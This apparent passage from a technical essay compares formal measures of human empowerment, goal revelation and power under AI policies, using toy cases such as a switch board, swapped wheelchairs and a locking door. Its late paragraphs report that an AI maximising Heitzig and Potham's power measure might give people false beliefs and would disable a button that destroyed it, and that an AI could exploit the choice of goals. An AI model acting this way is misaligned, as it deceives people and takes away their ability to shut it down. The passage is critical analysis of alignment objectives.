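Empowerment is the most information that the person's actions could carry into the trajectory ξ under any behaviour. I(A → ξ) is how much their actions carry when they behave as they actually do. It is directed, so it excludes information that flows back from states to actions when the person reacts to events. I(G; ξ), which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, is how much an observer of the trajectory would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. It can't exceed I(A → ξ), because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

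B is a lower limit on revelation that depends on how well the person can attain their goals. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, and no trajectory satisfies more than one. An observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. This guess is wrong at most a fraction e of the time, where e = 1 − Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ / N. A standard result, Fano's inequality, converts that error rate into information:

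B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

Here h is the entropy function used earlier for the request channel, and B is zero when the guess could be no better than chance. With two goals, each attained 90% of the time, and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and B is 0.53 bits. As the person's power approaches log₂ N, so does B, which means that someone who can attain every goal must reveal which one they are pursuing.

None of the inequalities works in the other direction. The clearest case against empowerment has a person with four possible goals, a board of seven switches and three steps in which to act. The AI has to choose between two policies:

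| AI's policy | Person's empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, goals blocked | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Goals available, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches working, the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each of three steps. That gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits, but none of them is useful to the person. With the goals available, the person can go to any of four goals at any of the three steps, or never go, which gives 13 trajectories, or log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. An AI that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches. Adding switches would strengthen that preference without making any goal attainable.

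Goal revelation avoids that mistake, but it can give the same score to an interface that works and one that delivers the wrong outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two interfaces for a person with two possible goals. The first gives the person the outcome they are pursuing 90% of the time, and otherwise a failure that is the same for both goals. The second swaps the two goals' outcomes. An observer can tell which goal the person has 90% of the time with either interface, so revelation is 0.9 bits for both, even though the person's chance of attaining their goal is 0.9 with the first and 0 with the second. The same problem arises with the working and swapped wheelchairs, which each have 1 bit of revelation.

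Because these examples were built to separate the measures, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. In every environment the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, but empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in only 57.8% of environments, and revelation and B in 41.8%. The setting favoured agreement, since every outcome was a goal and nobody had swapped anything.

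They also give a version that an operator could estimate from logs of a deployed system. The estimate requires the fraction of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing and the average number of goals each trajectory satisfied. Suppose there are four goals and each trajectory satisfies one on average. If people attain the goal they want 90% of the time, revelation must be at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. At 25%, the rate expected by chance, the lower limit is zero. At 0% it rises to 0.42 bits, because consistently missing a goal is also informative. An operator therefore has to check whether people do better or worse than chance before treating the figure as good news. Someone also has to label each interaction with the goal the person was pursuing, which the operator may find hard to determine.

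### Reporting both figures

Suppose the person in the original flat always goes to the second room when the AI asks. In one version the door stays open behind them, and in another it locks until the AI next asks, which it doesn't plan to do. An observer sees the same behaviour in both, because the person is content in the second room and doesn't try to leave.

| Door | AI's empowerment | POWER of a patient AI | Person's power after moving |
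|---|---|---|---|
| Stays open | 2 bits | 0.80 | 1 bit |
| Locks | 2 bits | 0.80 | 0 bits |

The person's figure counts two goals, being in the first room and being in the second, with γ_h close to 1. It differs between the rows because it depends on what the person could do if they wanted something else, whereas the AI's figure depends only on what the person actually does. A modeller who reported only the AI's power could not tell a helpful request from one that confines the person, and a modeller who reported only the person's power could not tell that the AI can place them in either room.

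However, the AI's figure covers everything the AI could do, while the person's figure assumes that the AI follows one particular policy. If the AI can lock the door at any time but has no plan to, the person still has 1 bit. A modeller worried about what the AI might do should calculate the person's power under several possible AI policies and report the range, which here is 0 to 1 bit.

When several people are present, a total of their power can hide who has lost power. Heitzig and Potham's total, −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξP_h), is designed to limit this. P_h is each person's power, and ξ sets how strongly the total penalises inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, the total is 0. If one of them loses their bit, no increase in the other's power can bring the total back to 0. Listing each person's power separately would be simpler and would also show who lost power.

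### Whose goals, and whose model

The person's figure depends on which goals the modeller includes. Suppose the second room has four chairs, and the modeller replaces the single goal of being in that room with four goals, one for sitting in each chair. The person then has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with the door open and 2 bits with it locked, so confinement lowers the figure by 0.32 bits instead of 1. In the case with the switches, a person whose goals were to flip particular switches would be better off with the board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that all their figures depend on the chosen goals, and that an AI rewarded for increasing a person's power could exploit that choice.

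The modeller also has to supply the person's policy for each goal, including goals they may never have had. If someone who wanted to leave the second room would do so only half the time, their power with the door open is 0.32 bits instead of 1. The result for the swapped wheelchair depends even more on the assumed policy. The person has no attainable goals only while they keep pressing the wrong button. If they noticed the swap, they could attain both goals again, which is why their empowerment is the same with either chair. A very low figure can therefore reflect the person's ignorance of how something works as much as a lack of options, and the two have different remedies.

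Heitzig and Potham's model of human power also holds people's policies fixed when the AI's policy changes. People can adapt to what the AI has done, but not to its policy, which the model assumes they can't observe. Their earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), mixed habit with limited rationality and assumed that people plan for the worst action the AI has not publicly ruled out. Someone who disliked the dark would then refuse to change rooms until the AI had committed to leaving the lamp on. The commitment increases what that person can attain, so an AI that maximised the measure would have a reason to make it. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to create that incentive and not for realism, which makes it less suitable for estimating how much power real people have.

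The figure for a person's power also doesn't replace an account of the AI's means. Heitzig and Potham require C to depend only on the probabilities of trajectories. If a true warning and a lie about the boiler lead to the same trajectories for each of the person's goals, the person has the same power after either. Heitzig and Potham accept that an AI maximising their measure might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them coordinate badly. They also predict that it would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently end its help. In both cases, measured human power can increase because of something that people might reasonably want to forbid.

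A trolley with a dial for its destination could also have a power figure, if someone wrote down a policy for each setting of the dial. The figure would be 1 bit with the door open and 0 bits with it locked. Kenton and colleagues' test gives a reason to exclude this trolley, because it would not learn to use a rewired dial, but the test would not exclude a machine that could. Heitzig and Potham expect that deciding who counts as human will become a problem when their measure covers very large populations.
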